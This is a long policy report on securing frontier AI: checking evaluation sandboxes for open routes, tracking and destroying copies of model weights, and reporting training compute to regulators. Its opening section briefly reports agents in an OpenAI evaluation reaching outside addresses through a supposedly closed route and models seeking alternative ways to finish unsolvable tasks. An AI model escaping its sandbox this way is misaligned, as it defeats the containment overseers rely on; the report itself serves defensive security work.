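Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to verify the sandbox before each evaluation. By default, the only outside connection should be to the service that runs the model, and the keys for that service should stay outside the sandbox. These rules are a good basis for a more general check, which can start with the record of what the environment should contain.

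1. List every route out of the sandbox and every credential that a program inside it could use. For each approved service, include the places that the service itself can reach.
2. Test outbound connections from inside the sandbox, including ones that the record describes as blocked. Do this before the model starts, and use harmless requests to addresses that the tester controls.
3. Compare the results with the record and explain every difference. An unexpected connection should stop the test until someone has closed it or approved it.
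4. Name one person who owns the environment, receives its alarms and can stop the test.
5. Set an expiry date for the approval, the credentials and the environment itself.

For a hypothetical sandbox, the comparison in the third step might look like this:

| Route or credential | In the record | What the check finds | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service that runs the model | Allowed | Works as described | Keep |
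| Direct internet connection | Blocked | A test page loads | Close it and repeat the check |
| Package service | Allowed, internal only | The service can reach the internet | Replace it with a fixed copy of the packages |
| Old file server | Not listed | Responds from inside the sandbox | Disconnect it and find its owner |
| Cloud key from an earlier test | Not listed | Still valid | Cancel it |

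The second row is essentially the error at Irregular, and the third is the weakness in OpenAI's environment. A fixed copy of the packages is less convenient because someone has to update it by hand, but it removes the need for an internet connection.

A connection test can prove that a route is open, but not that every route is closed. On 6 July, after OpenAI had rebuilt Artifactory, three attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed, but an agent succeeded about 35 hours later. A sandbox that passes the check therefore still needs live monitoring. Anthropic also asks its partners to have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox under close human supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox.

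Testers should also check the instructions given to the model. Anthropic recommends writing "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because if the network is misconfigured, the latter becomes false and may encourage the model to treat real systems as simulated, while the former still applies. Testers should also confirm that the task can be solved, since models often look for other ways to finish a task that they can't complete as intended. Before the OpenAI incident, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another.

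Doing all this by hand would be impractical for a company that runs hundreds of thousands of tests, but many runs use copies of the same environment. Software can repeat the connection test for each copy, and a person needs to review the record only when the design changes or the approval expires. The owner needs authority to stop a test as well as approve it. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff had traced an alarm to the right evaluation, but the run continued.

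For a two-week series of tests, the expiry date could be the day after the last planned run. On that day the credentials should stop working and the machines should shut down, unless the owner repeats the check and renews the approval.

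## Accounting for every copy of a model's weights

An approval for a sandbox can expire after two weeks, but developers may keep a model's weights for years and copy them many times. A thief needs only one copy, so if a developer guards nine copies well and has forgotten a tenth, the weights are only about as safe as the tenth.

### How copies outlive their records

Training software regularly saves a checkpoint, a snapshot from which the run can continue after a crash. A run that saves one every hour for 90 days produces 2,160. The software usually deletes old checkpoints, but if it misses 1 per cent, about 22 remain. After training, engineers copy the finished weights to test servers, convert them to shorter number formats and send them to the clusters that serve customers. Any of these steps can leave a copy that nobody tracks.

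| Stage | Copy | How it can outlive its record |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Checkpoints | The clean-up program skips a folder |
| Evaluation | A copy on a test server | The test ends and the tester moves to another project |
| Serving customers | Copies on the servers' local disks | The developer withdraws the model but doesn't clear the disks |
| Partner's cloud | Copies on another company's machines | The contract ends but the partner's backups remain |
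| Backup | Tapes or disks in another building | Staff delete the original and forget the backup |
| Repair | A failed disk | A technician returns it to the manufacturer under warranty |
| Retirement | Disks in old servers | A dealer resells them without wiping them |

Copies held by partners are especially hard to track. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* quotes OpenAI's October 2023 statement that it shared the weights of its unreleased models only with its partner Microsoft. Even with one partner, OpenAI would have depended partly on Microsoft's records to know where every copy was.

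No one is publicly known to have stolen model weights through a forgotten system. The American research organisation RAND (2024) counted one leading model, or arguably two, that had leaked irreversibly. The first was Meta's LLaMA, which someone posted online in 2023 after Meta had shared it with outside researchers. The second was a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive blamed an employee of an early customer. Both leaks came from people who had legitimately received a copy.

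*Closing the AI Security Gap* describes several exposures at Anthropic in spring 2026, none of which was a theft of weights. In the most serious, an unauthorised group reached the model Mythos Preview through a contractor's access. A developer can cut off that kind of access but can't take back a stolen copy of the weights.

The lack of a public case is only weak evidence that the risk is small. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A developer would also be unlikely to notice the theft of a copy it had forgotten.

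### What security standards and commitments require

RAND interviewed 32 experts for its report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, and defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the attackers each should stop. The rules for copies become stricter at each level:

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the rules for copies |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Encrypt the weights as well as possible and log who uses them |
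| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Keep weights on servers only, and either block stray copies or search for them regularly |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Keep weights in a few centrally managed places, where staff can't simply make another copy |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolate the storage and use hardware to limit how fast data can leave |
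| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Store weights on a completely isolated network, except for production use |

RAND describes centralising all copies on a limited number of controlled systems as a critical part of SL2, because it is a "prerequisite for many other forms of security and control". But its detailed rules for that level allow researchers to have untracked copies on the internal network, as long as every copy meets the other requirements. A developer could therefore reach SL2 without a full list of copies. SL3 is the first level where a complete list looks realistic, because there are few copies and staff can't freely add more.

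RAND thought nobody could achieve SL5 in 2024. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the first version of a standard for it, and concentrates on facilities, hardware and staff because these take years to plan. Its 43 controls are meant to protect against the most capable states by 2028 or 2029. Its *Security architecture* keeps weights in "enclaves", each within a single facility, with physical limits on how fast data can cross the boundary. Transfers too large for those limits have to travel on encrypted physical media, so each one creates another disk to track and eventually destroy.

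The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* lists decision-makers at AI companies among the more than 50 participants developing an SL5 standard, but taking part doesn't commit a company to adopting it.

Developers' own commitments are often more general. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found weight security in 11 companies' policies, but a company can promise to guard its weights without promising to list the copies. The European Union's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is more specific. According to ASIS, an association of security professionals, it calls for a secure internal registry of every device and location that stores an unreleased model's weights. Developers must also prevent unauthorised copying to devices they don't manage. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code that year, while Meta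 refused.

The code requires developers to protect a model until they publish its weights or securely delete them. A developer that relies on deletion needs to know that it has deleted every copy. The code also exempts a model if anyone can download a more capable one. This is sensible because a thief gains little from a forgotten copy of a model worse than a free one.

### The test account at Microsoft

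A case from ordinary IT shows how old systems escape control. A Russian state hacking group got into Microsoft's corporate email through what Microsoft (2024) called a "legacy non-production test tenant account". A tenant is a separate area of a cloud service with its own users and permissions. According to Microsoft's *Midnight Blizzard guidance for responders on nation state attack* (2024), the account had no multifactor authentication, which requires a second check in addition to the password.

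The intrusion began in late November 2023, and Microsoft detected it about seven weeks later, on 12 January 2024. The attackers used the account's permissions to read a very small percentage of staff mailboxes, including those of senior leaders and security staff. In January Microsoft had no evidence that they had reached source code or AI systems. In March it told investors that the group was using information from the emails to get into other systems and had reached some of Microsoft's source code.

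Microsoft doesn't say whether anyone was responsible for the test account, so it may have been neglected rather than forgotten. The account would have been far less useful to the attackers if it had had no permissions outside its own tenant. A developer should therefore record which machines hold its weights and which old accounts can reach them.

The clean-up that followed gives an idea of how much a large company can accumulate. TechTarget's *Microsoft issues first Secure Future Initiative report* says that Microsoft removed 730,000 unused apps and 5.75 million inactive tenants. By April 2025 the number of tenants removed had reached 6.3 million. These are not counts of forgotten machines, and most of the tenants may have been harmless. Microsoft also reported that its central inventory covered more than 99 per cent of the physical equipment on its production network. That figure is useful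 only if Microsoft counted the equipment independently of the inventory.

### Morgan Stanley's missing disks

The second case is about disposal. In 2016 Morgan Stanley's wealth management arm closed two data centres and hired a moving company to remove the equipment. The contract said a specialist firm would wipe the disks. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC's) *In the Matter of Morgan Stanley Smith Barney LLC* (2022) describes what happened instead. The bank settled without admitting or denying the findings.

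The moving company soon stopped using the specialist and sold the equipment to another firm, which believed that someone had already wiped the disks. The moving company still charged the bank for wiping them and sent it "certificates of destruction" that stated only that the buyer had taken possession of the equipment. Nobody at the bank read them. The bank could also have checked the specialist's database of the devices it handled, which was available at any time. The entries stopped when the moving company dropped the specialist.

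The bank found out in October 2017, when a consultant in Oklahoma wrote that he had bought some of its disks in an online auction and could read the data. The moving company had handled about 4,900 devices. Many stored no data, but 53 storage units contained about 1,000 hard drives in total. In 2021 the bank recovered another 14 drives, 13 of which held at least 140,000 pieces of customers' personal information. Most of the drives are still missing.

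The bank also lost 42 smaller servers from its branches. After retiring about 500 such servers in 2019, it discovered that four were missing, and a wider check of its historical records found that another 38 were gone. The wider check also covered devices retired earlier, so 42 out of 500 is not the loss rate. The servers had always been able to encrypt their data, but the bank did not turn encryption on until 2018. Because of a manufacturer's flaw, the encryption then protected only new data.

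Across both failures, the bank had to notify about 15 million customers, and it paid a $35 million penalty.

### How model weights differ from emails and customer records

Most of this could happen to model weights. AI developers also use test accounts, replace servers and hire other companies to dispose of them. A certificate that nobody reads protects weights no better than it protects customer records. But these cases can't show how often developers lose copies. Weights also differ from emails and customer records in ways that mostly help the defender.

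One difference is size. A single stolen email can be valuable, but a thief needs most or all of a model's weights to run it properly. The time needed to copy them over a network is

time = size of the weights ÷ speed of the connection.

A model the size of Kimi K3 takes up 1.56 TB. Copying it over an ordinary office connection of one gigabit a second takes about three and a half hours. If the developer limits outgoing data to one megabyte a second, copying takes 18 days, which gives the developer much more time to notice it. The limit need not interfere with serving customers, because a cluster that produces 100,000 tokens a second, at roughly four bytes each, sends out only 0.4 megabytes a second.

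Size is less of an obstacle to physical theft, because network limits don't apply to a disk or tape that someone carries out of the building. Storage systems often spread a large file over many disks, so one stolen disk may hold only a fragment. The bank's storage units worked this way, but the movers took them away with the drives still in place. A current LTO-9 backup tape holds 18 TB, enough for eleven complete copies of such a model.

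Encryption is also easier to manage for weights than for customer records, which many programs and employees need to read. Only a few programs need to read the weights, so a developer can keep control of the keys in one place.

### A ledger of copies

A ledger of copies is an asset inventory for weights. Each copy gets its own entry, as in this hypothetical ledger for a model called A:

| Identifier | Location | Key holder | Purpose | Expiry | Proof of deletion |
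|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-01 | Training cluster, main storage | Developer | Final checkpoint | Review every six months | Still in use |
| A-02 | Developer's serving cluster | Developer | Serving customers | When the model retires | Still in use |
| A-03 | Partner's cloud | Developer | Serving customers | End of contract | Still in use |
| A-04 | Evaluation server 12 | Developer | Two-week safety test | 15 March | Key destroyed and disk wiped on 16 March, confirmed by a second person |
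| A-05 | Backup tape 0381 | Developer | Recovery after a disaster | One year | Still in storage |
| A-06 | Failed disk from A-02 | Developer | Waiting for destruction | 30 days | Certificate due, with the disk's serial number |

A developer and its disposal company can avoid mismatched records by agreeing beforehand which serial number to use for each drive. In another Morgan Stanley project, the moving company supplied a certificate for 244 drives, but its serial numbers did not match the bank's records because each drive had more than one and the two companies had recorded different ones. By then the drives no longer existed, so the bank had to ask the manufacturers to confirm that both sets of numbers belonged to the same drives.

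To find unlisted copies, staff have to search the storage systems and compare the results with the ledger. Searching for the file's fingerprint (a short code calculated from its contents) finds exact duplicates but misses copies that have been compressed, encrypted or converted to another format. Searching for very large files finds more of these altered copies, but also turns up datasets and videos.

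Another check is to compare the ledger with the key system's log. If every machine must request a key before reading the weights, the log will list them all. A request from a machine that isn't in the ledger points to either a missing entry or an intruder. This check won't find copies that nobody opens, such as an old backup, or unencrypted copies, which can be read without a key.

A separate ledger entry for every disk in a large cluster would be impractical. One entry per cluster is enough if software lists the disks in it, but a disk needs its own entry once it leaves the cluster. The developer should also restrict access to the ledger.

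### Making forgotten copies useless

Encryption can protect even copies that are missing from the ledger. A central system holds the key to the encrypted weights and releases it only to approved machines, ideally after they have proved what software they are running. Every copy of the encrypted file needs the same key, so destroying the key makes all of them unreadable, including the ones nobody remembers. A 256-bit key has about 10^77 possible values, and a machine that tried 10^18 of them a second would need about 10^51 years to find the right one.

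This works only if no usable key or unencrypted copy survives, and there are several ways it can fail:

- Someone saved an unencrypted copy, perhaps while converting the weights to another format.
- A second copy of the key exists, for example in a backup. RAND mentions that in 2023 Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 TB of data, including backups of employees' computers with keys and passwords in them.
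- The weights were already on the disk before anyone switched on encryption, as with the data on Morgan Stanley's branch servers.
- A partner encrypted its copy with its own key, which the developer can't destroy.
- A thief took the key, or the unencrypted weights, before the developer acted.

A developer also can't destroy a key that it still needs for another copy. If the test server and the serving cluster share a key, destroying it at the end of the test would stop the service. It is better to encrypt each copy in the ledger with its own key, so that the developer can destroy each key separately. This means more keys to manage, but software can automate most of that.

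Losing a key by accident is the opposite danger. RAND cites an estimate of $78 million for training GPT-4, so a developer has good reason to keep a spare key for its main copy. At SL5, however, RAND would allow no system for recovering lost keys, because a thief could use it too. One compromise is to keep a closely guarded spare key for the main copy and none for temporary copies, which engineers can remake from the main one.

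### Disposing of the disks

Key destruction is one of the methods in SP 800-88, the guideline on erasing storage media from NIST, the US standards agency. NIST distinguishes three degrees of erasure:

| Method | What it involves | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | Overwriting the data with ordinary commands | Simple recovery with ordinary software |
| Purge | Stronger erasure built into the device, or destroying its encryption keys | Recovery in a well-equipped laboratory |
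| Destroy | Shredding, melting or burning the device | The same, and nobody can use the device again |

Clearing is a poor choice for valuable weights. Solid-state drives keep spare areas that ordinary overwriting may not reach, and a state that wants the weights may be able to recover the leftover data in a laboratory. Purging lets the developer reuse or sell the disk, but a failed disk may not accept commands, so the safest course is to destroy it on site instead of returning it under warranty. A replacement drive costs little compared with the value of the weights.

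NIST advises against relying on key destruction to erase a disk that held sensitive data before its encryption was switched on. Morgan Stanley's branch servers had held such data unencrypted, so the advice would have applied to them even without the manufacturer's flaw.

NIST also recommends checking the result and recording it in a certificate with the device's serial number, the method, the date and the person responsible. The developer then has to compare the certificate with the ledger. A developer that rents cloud servers usually can't inspect the disk, so it has to rely on the provider's word and the destruction of the key. Destroying the key is more reliable proof if the developer held the only one.

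### Whether other defences should come first

Some security teams might prefer to spend their money on outbound limits and insider controls. Both known leaks support this preference, because they involved people who had received a copy of the weights, not a forgotten copy. The experts RAND interviewed generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. *AI companies aren't planning to secure*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, criticised an earlier version of Anthropic's security standard for making an exception for some insiders. The post argued that a company vulnerable to many insiders is also vulnerable to many outsiders, because outsiders can break into an insider's account.

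Outbound limits can also slow a theft after other defences have failed. Some of RAND's experts thought the limits were extremely useful and would hardly affect legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and would seriously disrupt it. Isolation isn't perfect either. One expert told RAND that tests on classified networks, which are supposed to have no outside connection, found about 300 unintended communications a year.

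An outbound limit's main weakness is that it protects only the copies behind it. A developer might restrict its serving cluster to one megabyte a second and still have a checkpoint on an old research server with a normal office connection. Anyone who found it could copy it in an afternoon. RAND's order of priorities partly reflects this, since controlling copies begins at SL2, insider controls at SL3 and hardware limits on outgoing data at SL4. RAND generally recommends completing one level before investing in the next.

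A basic ledger is also much cheaper than special hardware or an isolated data centre. It seems best to start with the ledger, delete the copies nobody needs and move the rest behind common controls, then spend most of the money on limiting outbound data and guarding against insiders. Many insider controls depend on these first steps, because staff who can't make extra copies can't leave them behind or take them home. Searching every old tape and disk can wait if the developer has destroyed the only key that decrypts them, or if the model on them is weaker than one that anyone can download.

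## Reporting compute to a regulator without leaving machines out

A regulator usually has no list of the developer's machines to compare with a compute report, so it is unlikely to notice if some are missing.

Some rules are based on the arithmetic used to train one model, measured in FLOP. Others are based on a site's capacity, measured in FLOP/s or kilowatts, even if its machines are idle.

| Rule | What it measures | Threshold | What the company reports | Status in December 2026 |
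|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Training compute of a model | 10^25 FLOP | An estimate in FLOP and the method | In force, with fines since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Training compute of a model | 10^26 operations | No compute figure | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Training compute of a model | 10^26 operations | No compute figure | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | Training compute of a model | 10^26 operations | Training plans, security and test results | Ended in January 2025 |
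| US Executive Order 14110 | Capacity of a cluster | 10^20 operations per second | Location and total capacity | Ended in January 2025 |
| EU data-centre reporting | Power of a site | 500 kilowatts | Power, energy, water and server capacity | In force, with yearly reports |

Leaving out a forgotten, idle machine makes a capacity figure wrong, because capacity includes idle machines. It doesn't affect the FLOP figure for training a model, because the machine did none of that work. A training figure is wrong when the person estimating it doesn't know about a machine that worked on the model. For example, a research team might rent a cluster from its own budget, or the inventory might list a training cluster as a test system.

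### What counts towards the EU threshold

The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. Its provider, usually the developer, must then evaluate the model, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to calculate a model's training compute. They are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

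Providers should estimate the total before the main training run starts. If they expect to cross the threshold, they have to notify the Commission within two weeks, giving the figure to two significant digits and describing their method. If they don't, they should keep monitoring their compute for the rest of the model's life. Later training by the same provider counts towards the total, including compute from a cluster used for fine-tuning a year after release.

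As a general rule, the European Commission wants providers to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, with some exceptions:

| Work | Counts towards the total? |
|---|---|
| Main training run and later fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data for training, including samples thrown away | Yes |
| Training other models whose weights went into this one | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that anyone can access | No |
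| Testing the finished model | No |
| Exploratory experiments that only teach the researchers something | No |
| Failed experiments in generating synthetic data | No |
| Training a separate model that scores the main model's answers | No |

A list of machines is therefore not enough to calculate the total. If a team generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts, but if it discards all 100 because the experiment failed, none of it counts. The team can make that decision weeks after the machines did the work, so a provider needs a record of what each large job was for and whether its output ended up in the model.

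An understated total can also affect other companies. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the original developer reports 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP but used 10.5 × 10^24, the second company's limit appears to be 3.0 × 10^24 instead of 3.5 × 10^24.

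### An unlisted cluster close to the threshold

The first of the two estimation methods that the European Commission describes starts from the hardware. It is the formula for training time, rearranged:

training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation.

Suppose a developer trains a model on 3,000 H100s for 88 days, or about 7.6 million seconds, at 40 per cent utilisation. The total is 3,000 × 7.6 million × 989 trillion × 0.4, or about 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP. This is 10 per cent below the threshold, so the developer doesn't notify the Commission.

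Suppose another team used 500 H100s on an unlisted cluster for the same 88 days, also at 40 per cent utilisation. Their work adds 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP and brings the total to about 1.05 × 10^25, which is over the threshold.

Whether the developer has crossed the threshold depends on what work the 500 chips did, and how much. Fine-tuning the model and generating private training data count. Exploratory experiments and testing the model don't, so if the chips did only that, the first figure was right. At 40 per cent utilisation, the extra cluster would have to spend at least 57 of the 88 days on work that counts for the total to cross the threshold. If it did such work for all 88 days, it would need an average utilisation of at least 26 per cent. That may be hard to reach when generating text, because the chips sit idle much of the time while data loads from memory.

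The European Commission accepts an estimate if the provider believes it to be accurate within 30 per cent. In this example, the omission makes the true total about 17 per cent higher than the estimate, which is within the margin. The developer could therefore have made an acceptable estimate and still have crossed the legal threshold. The margin is meant for honest uncertainty, so it wouldn't excuse a developer that knew about the cluster and left it out.

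The two-week notification period starts when the model meets the threshold or the provider learns that it will. Read literally, this means a developer who finds the missing cluster six months later has already missed the deadline. The developer should still notify the Commission at once, but the guidelines don't cover how the Commission would treat an honest mistake.

Developers with estimates just below the 10^25 FLOP threshold need to look hardest for missing machines. If the true total is 30 per cent above the estimate, an estimate over about 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP can hide a crossing. A developer in that range has good reason to search for unlisted clusters before deciding not to notify. A developer with an estimate of 2 × 10^24 FLOP would have reached the threshold only if it had missed four fifths of its compute.

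### Checking the estimate without a list of machines

The second method starts from the model. For large models that use all their weights for every token, training compute is roughly

6 × number of weights × number of training tokens.

Training a model with 100 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP, at roughly six FLOP per weight per token. This calculation doesn't use the number of chips, so missing chips don't affect it. If the training records show 17.5 trillion tokens instead, the result is 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, and a hardware estimate of 9.0 × 10^24 needs an explanation. The hardware estimate may have left out a cluster or used the wrong utilisation figure.

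The European Commission lets providers choose either method. Providers would do better to use both when the estimate is close to the threshold, since the second takes little work once the training settings are known. But the second method can also miss compute. If the developer generated ten times as much synthetic data as it kept, counting only the tokens in the final training set leaves out the compute used to generate all that data. The formula also needs adjusting for mixture-of-experts models. Counting all of Kimi K2's weights, for example, would overstate its training compute about thirtyfold.

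Errors in utilisation can be as large as those from missing machines. If the 3,000 listed H100s had run at 45 per cent utilisation instead of 40, they would have passed 10^25 FLOP on their own. The guidelines' example uses 989 trillion FLOP per second for an H100 rather than the inflated headline speed.

### State laws that ask for no figure

California and New York set their thresholds ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) shows that the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. The definition doesn't mention synthetic data or experiments, and sets no margin of error. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) uses almost identical wording.

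A developer above the threshold must publish a report on each new model, covering details such as its release date, languages and intended uses. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. Neither state requires these reports to include training compute. A developer that wrongly concludes it is below the 10^26 threshold can publish nothing, which leaves the regulator with no compute figure to check.

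An accidental omission is less likely to change the outcome at this scale. The earlier example would need 30,000 listed H100s and another 5,000 on an unlisted cluster. Son and colleagues' figures imply a price of up to $40,000 per chip, so the unlisted chips would have cost up to $200 million. A developer might misclassify the work of a cluster that size, but it would be very unlikely to forget the cluster itself.

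Both states could ask for more. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. According to AGORA, it must consider whether someone other than the developer can verify that a model is covered. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that a new office in the state's financial regulator can add reporting requirements. Large developers must give this office their owners' names and the addresses of their main office and New York offices, but not the addresses of their data centres. If the office required a compute estimate and the method behind it, as the EU does, it would at least have an estimate to check.

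Members of Congress have also proposed federal rules. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), from the AI policy news site Transformer, describes three major proposals, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

### The old American test for clusters

President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, from October 2023, required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. They also had to report any cluster with a theoretical capacity of more than 10^20 operations per second if its machines were in one data centre and connected by a fast network. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

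Reaching 10^20 operations per second takes about 101,000 H100s at 989 trillion each. The order covered integer operations and didn't specify how many bits each number should have. Since an H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, about 50,000 chips would have reached the threshold under a strict reading.

No overlooked rack could have triggered this test by itself. A rack with four eight-H100 servers has 32 chips, or about 0.03 per cent of the 101,000. It would have mattered only to a company whose cluster was already almost exactly at the limit. At Parshall's estimate of one kilowatt per H100, such a cluster draws about 100 megawatts before cooling, so the local electricity company would know about it even if it were missing from the owner's accounts.

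Companies above the limit also had to report the cluster's total capacity, and a missing rack would have made that total slightly too low. The bigger gap was that the limit applied to each data centre separately. At 16-bit speed, a company with 60,000 H100s in each of two cities would have exceeded the limit in total, but neither cluster would have reached it alone.

### How many European data centres reported

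No public figures show how many AI developers leave machines out of their compute reports. The closest large-scale evidence comes from the EU's Energy Efficiency Directive, which requires data centres to report their energy and water use if their installed computing equipment can draw at least 500 kilowatts. Data centres used only for defence or civil protection are exempt. The first reports to the European database were due in September 2024.

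*Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability* (EY and Borderstep, 2025), a study for the European Commission, found that 770 of an estimated 2,199 data centres, or 35 per cent, had reported by June 2025.

| Country or group | Estimated data centres | Reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 456 | 335 | 73% |
| France | 264 | 133 | 50% |
| Netherlands | 192 | 85 | 44% |
| Ireland | 123 | 18 | 15% |
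| Sweden | 103 | 7 | 7% |
| EU without Germany | 1,743 | 435 | 25% |
| Whole EU | 2,199 | 770 | 35% |

Six countries had no usable reports. One of them, Estonia, had sent ranges for three data centres instead of exact figures. Germany's result may be partly due to its national law, which requires data centres of 300 kilowatts or more to report, but half of France's data centres reported too.

The 35 per cent isn't a true compliance rate, because only 608 of the 770 were above 500 kilowatts and nobody knows how many of the 2,199 were. The EU had no independent list of who should have reported. If all 2,199 were above 500 kilowatts, the rate would be 28 per cent. If half of them were too small to have to report, it would be about 55 per cent. The estimate of 2,199 is also uncertain, since it relies partly on a website where data centres list themselves voluntarily. For Germany, EY and Borderstep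 give 529 data centres in one place and 456 in another.

Reports that did arrive were often incomplete or wrong. In the first year, operators could leave out most of the energy and water figures if they gave a reason. The average installed computing power was 17.1 megawatts, but the median was only 1.3 megawatts. If the average applied to all 770 data centres, their total would be about 13 gigawatts. Energy Connects' *EU sets energy standards for data centres amid soaring power demand* puts the capacity of all EU data centres in 2025 at 12 gigawatts. The two figures may not measure exactly the same thing, but a third of the data centres can't plausibly have more capacity than all of them together. A few operators may have entered watts where the form asked for kilowatts, which would make a site look a thousand times larger.

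Companies' own data centres may be especially likely to go unreported. In 2024 the Uptime Institute found only three among the 80 sites that had reported in the Netherlands. The second round of reporting doesn't seem to have solved the problems. The Uptime Institute's *Coverage and quality concerns persist in EU's EED data* (2026) reports that worries about confidentiality compromised that round, and that the Dutch data was again of poor quality.

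These results show that a large share of sites can go unreported under a new reporting duty, even though a data centre is much harder to overlook than a server. They can't be used to estimate how many machines a typical report leaves out, because they concern whole sites, and an operator may have failed to report because it didn't know about the rule, hadn't measured its energy use or didn't want to share the figures. A regulator looking for missing AI compute should probably check first which companies haven't reported at all.

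The scheme would also be a poor way to count AI chips, because it collects figures for power and server capacity but not for the number of accelerators. At one kilowatt each, the 500 unlisted H100s in the earlier example draw about 500 kilowatts, right at the reporting minimum. If they had their own building, a small error in that estimate could determine whether reporting was required. In a larger data centre, their power would be reported only as part of the total.

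Outsiders could help find missing sites if they could see who had reported. The European Commission publishes combined figures on a dashboard. Lighthouse Reports' *Why we made a legal filing to the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee* (2026) objects that officials withhold key environmental figures from the public. The convention is a treaty on access to environmental information. A list of site names, even without energy figures, would let neighbours and electricity companies point out missing buildings. A proposed rating scheme for data centres above 500 kilowatts might have a similar effect, because customers could ask why a data centre had no label. The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026) reports that the first labels should appear in 2027.

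In early 2024 the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics agency, began a compulsory emergency survey of electricity use by cryptocurrency miners. The mining company Riot Platforms and an industry group, the Texas Blockchain Council, sued because the agency had skipped the usual public consultation. Within weeks the EIA agreed to stop the survey and destroy the answers it had received. The case was about procedure, so it doesn't show that such surveys are unlawful, but skipping consultation to save time can leave a regulator with no data.

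### What cloud providers can see

Cloud providers' billing records don't depend on their customers' inventories, so they include rented clusters that a developer has forgotten. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, argue that providers could keep records for regulators, verify what customers report and cut off customers who break the rules. Executive Order 14110 had required American providers to identify foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend the checks to large domestic customers.

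A bill shows how many chips a customer rented and for how long, which is enough to calculate an upper limit on the compute used by assuming the chips always ran at full speed. At 40 per cent utilisation, that limit is two and a half times the real figure, so the provider also needs technical data on how busy the chips were. Heim and colleagues think providers could probably use such data to tell whether a customer was training a large model or running one, without reading the customer's code. They analysed what should be possible but did not test it, and they list disguised workloads as an unsolved problem.

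Without access to a customer's code and data, providers generally can't check what data the customer trained on or whether it ran a particular safety test. They would have the same difficulty with several of the EU's exceptions. A provider might recognise that a cluster was generating text, but it couldn't tell whether the customer later trained on that text, threw it away or published it.

Each provider also sees only its own part of the work. Suppose the developer in the earlier example rented 2,000 H100s from one cloud and 1,000 from another, and owned the remaining 500:

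| Where the chips are | H100s | FLOP in 88 days | Who has records |
|---|---|---|---|
| First cloud | 2,000 | 6.0 × 10^24 | First provider and developer |
| Second cloud | 1,000 | 3.0 × 10^24 | Second provider and developer |
| Developer's own building | 500 | 1.5 × 10^24 | Developer only |
| Total | 3,500 | 1.05 × 10^25 | Nobody, unless someone adds them up |

Neither provider sees more than 10^25 FLOP, so a rule that required them to report only customers above that figure would miss this developer. A regulator could set a lower limit for providers, perhaps a tenth of the threshold for models, and add up the reports for each customer. This would work only if the customer used the same legal name everywhere. If it rented some chips through a reseller, the cloud provider would see the reseller as its customer.

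Even then, the 500 chips in the developer's own building would be missing. This is a serious limitation because, as Heim and colleagues note, some leading AI companies run their own data centres. They argue that the same rules should apply to internal use, so that a company can't avoid them by acting as its own provider. But a company's records of its own use would not be independent. Colocation data centres, which rent out space for customers' own machines, are an intermediate case. The operator can measure each customer's electricity use but may not know what the machines are. The EU allowed these operators to estimate their server capacity in the first two rounds of energy reporting.

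The simplest way for an honest developer to use provider records is to ask each of its cloud providers for a yearly total of accelerator hours and compare the totals with its own list. Any difference is worth explaining before the developer estimates a model's training compute.

### Whether small omissions matter

Leaving a few machines out of a compute report may seem unimportant, because a compute threshold is only a rough way to identify dangerous models and counting one more rack doesn't change what a model can do. The European Commission calls training compute an imperfect proxy and accepts errors of 30 per cent. It can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and the provider of a model above it can argue that its model does not.

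The threshold is also old. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted to raise it, which the Commission can do without a new law. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that by April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to a change, and that tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 FLOP within months. Most of the largest models will exceed the threshold by so much that no plausible omission could bring their reported compute below it. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26, the compute from the 500 unlisted H100s would equal only 1.5 per cent of it.

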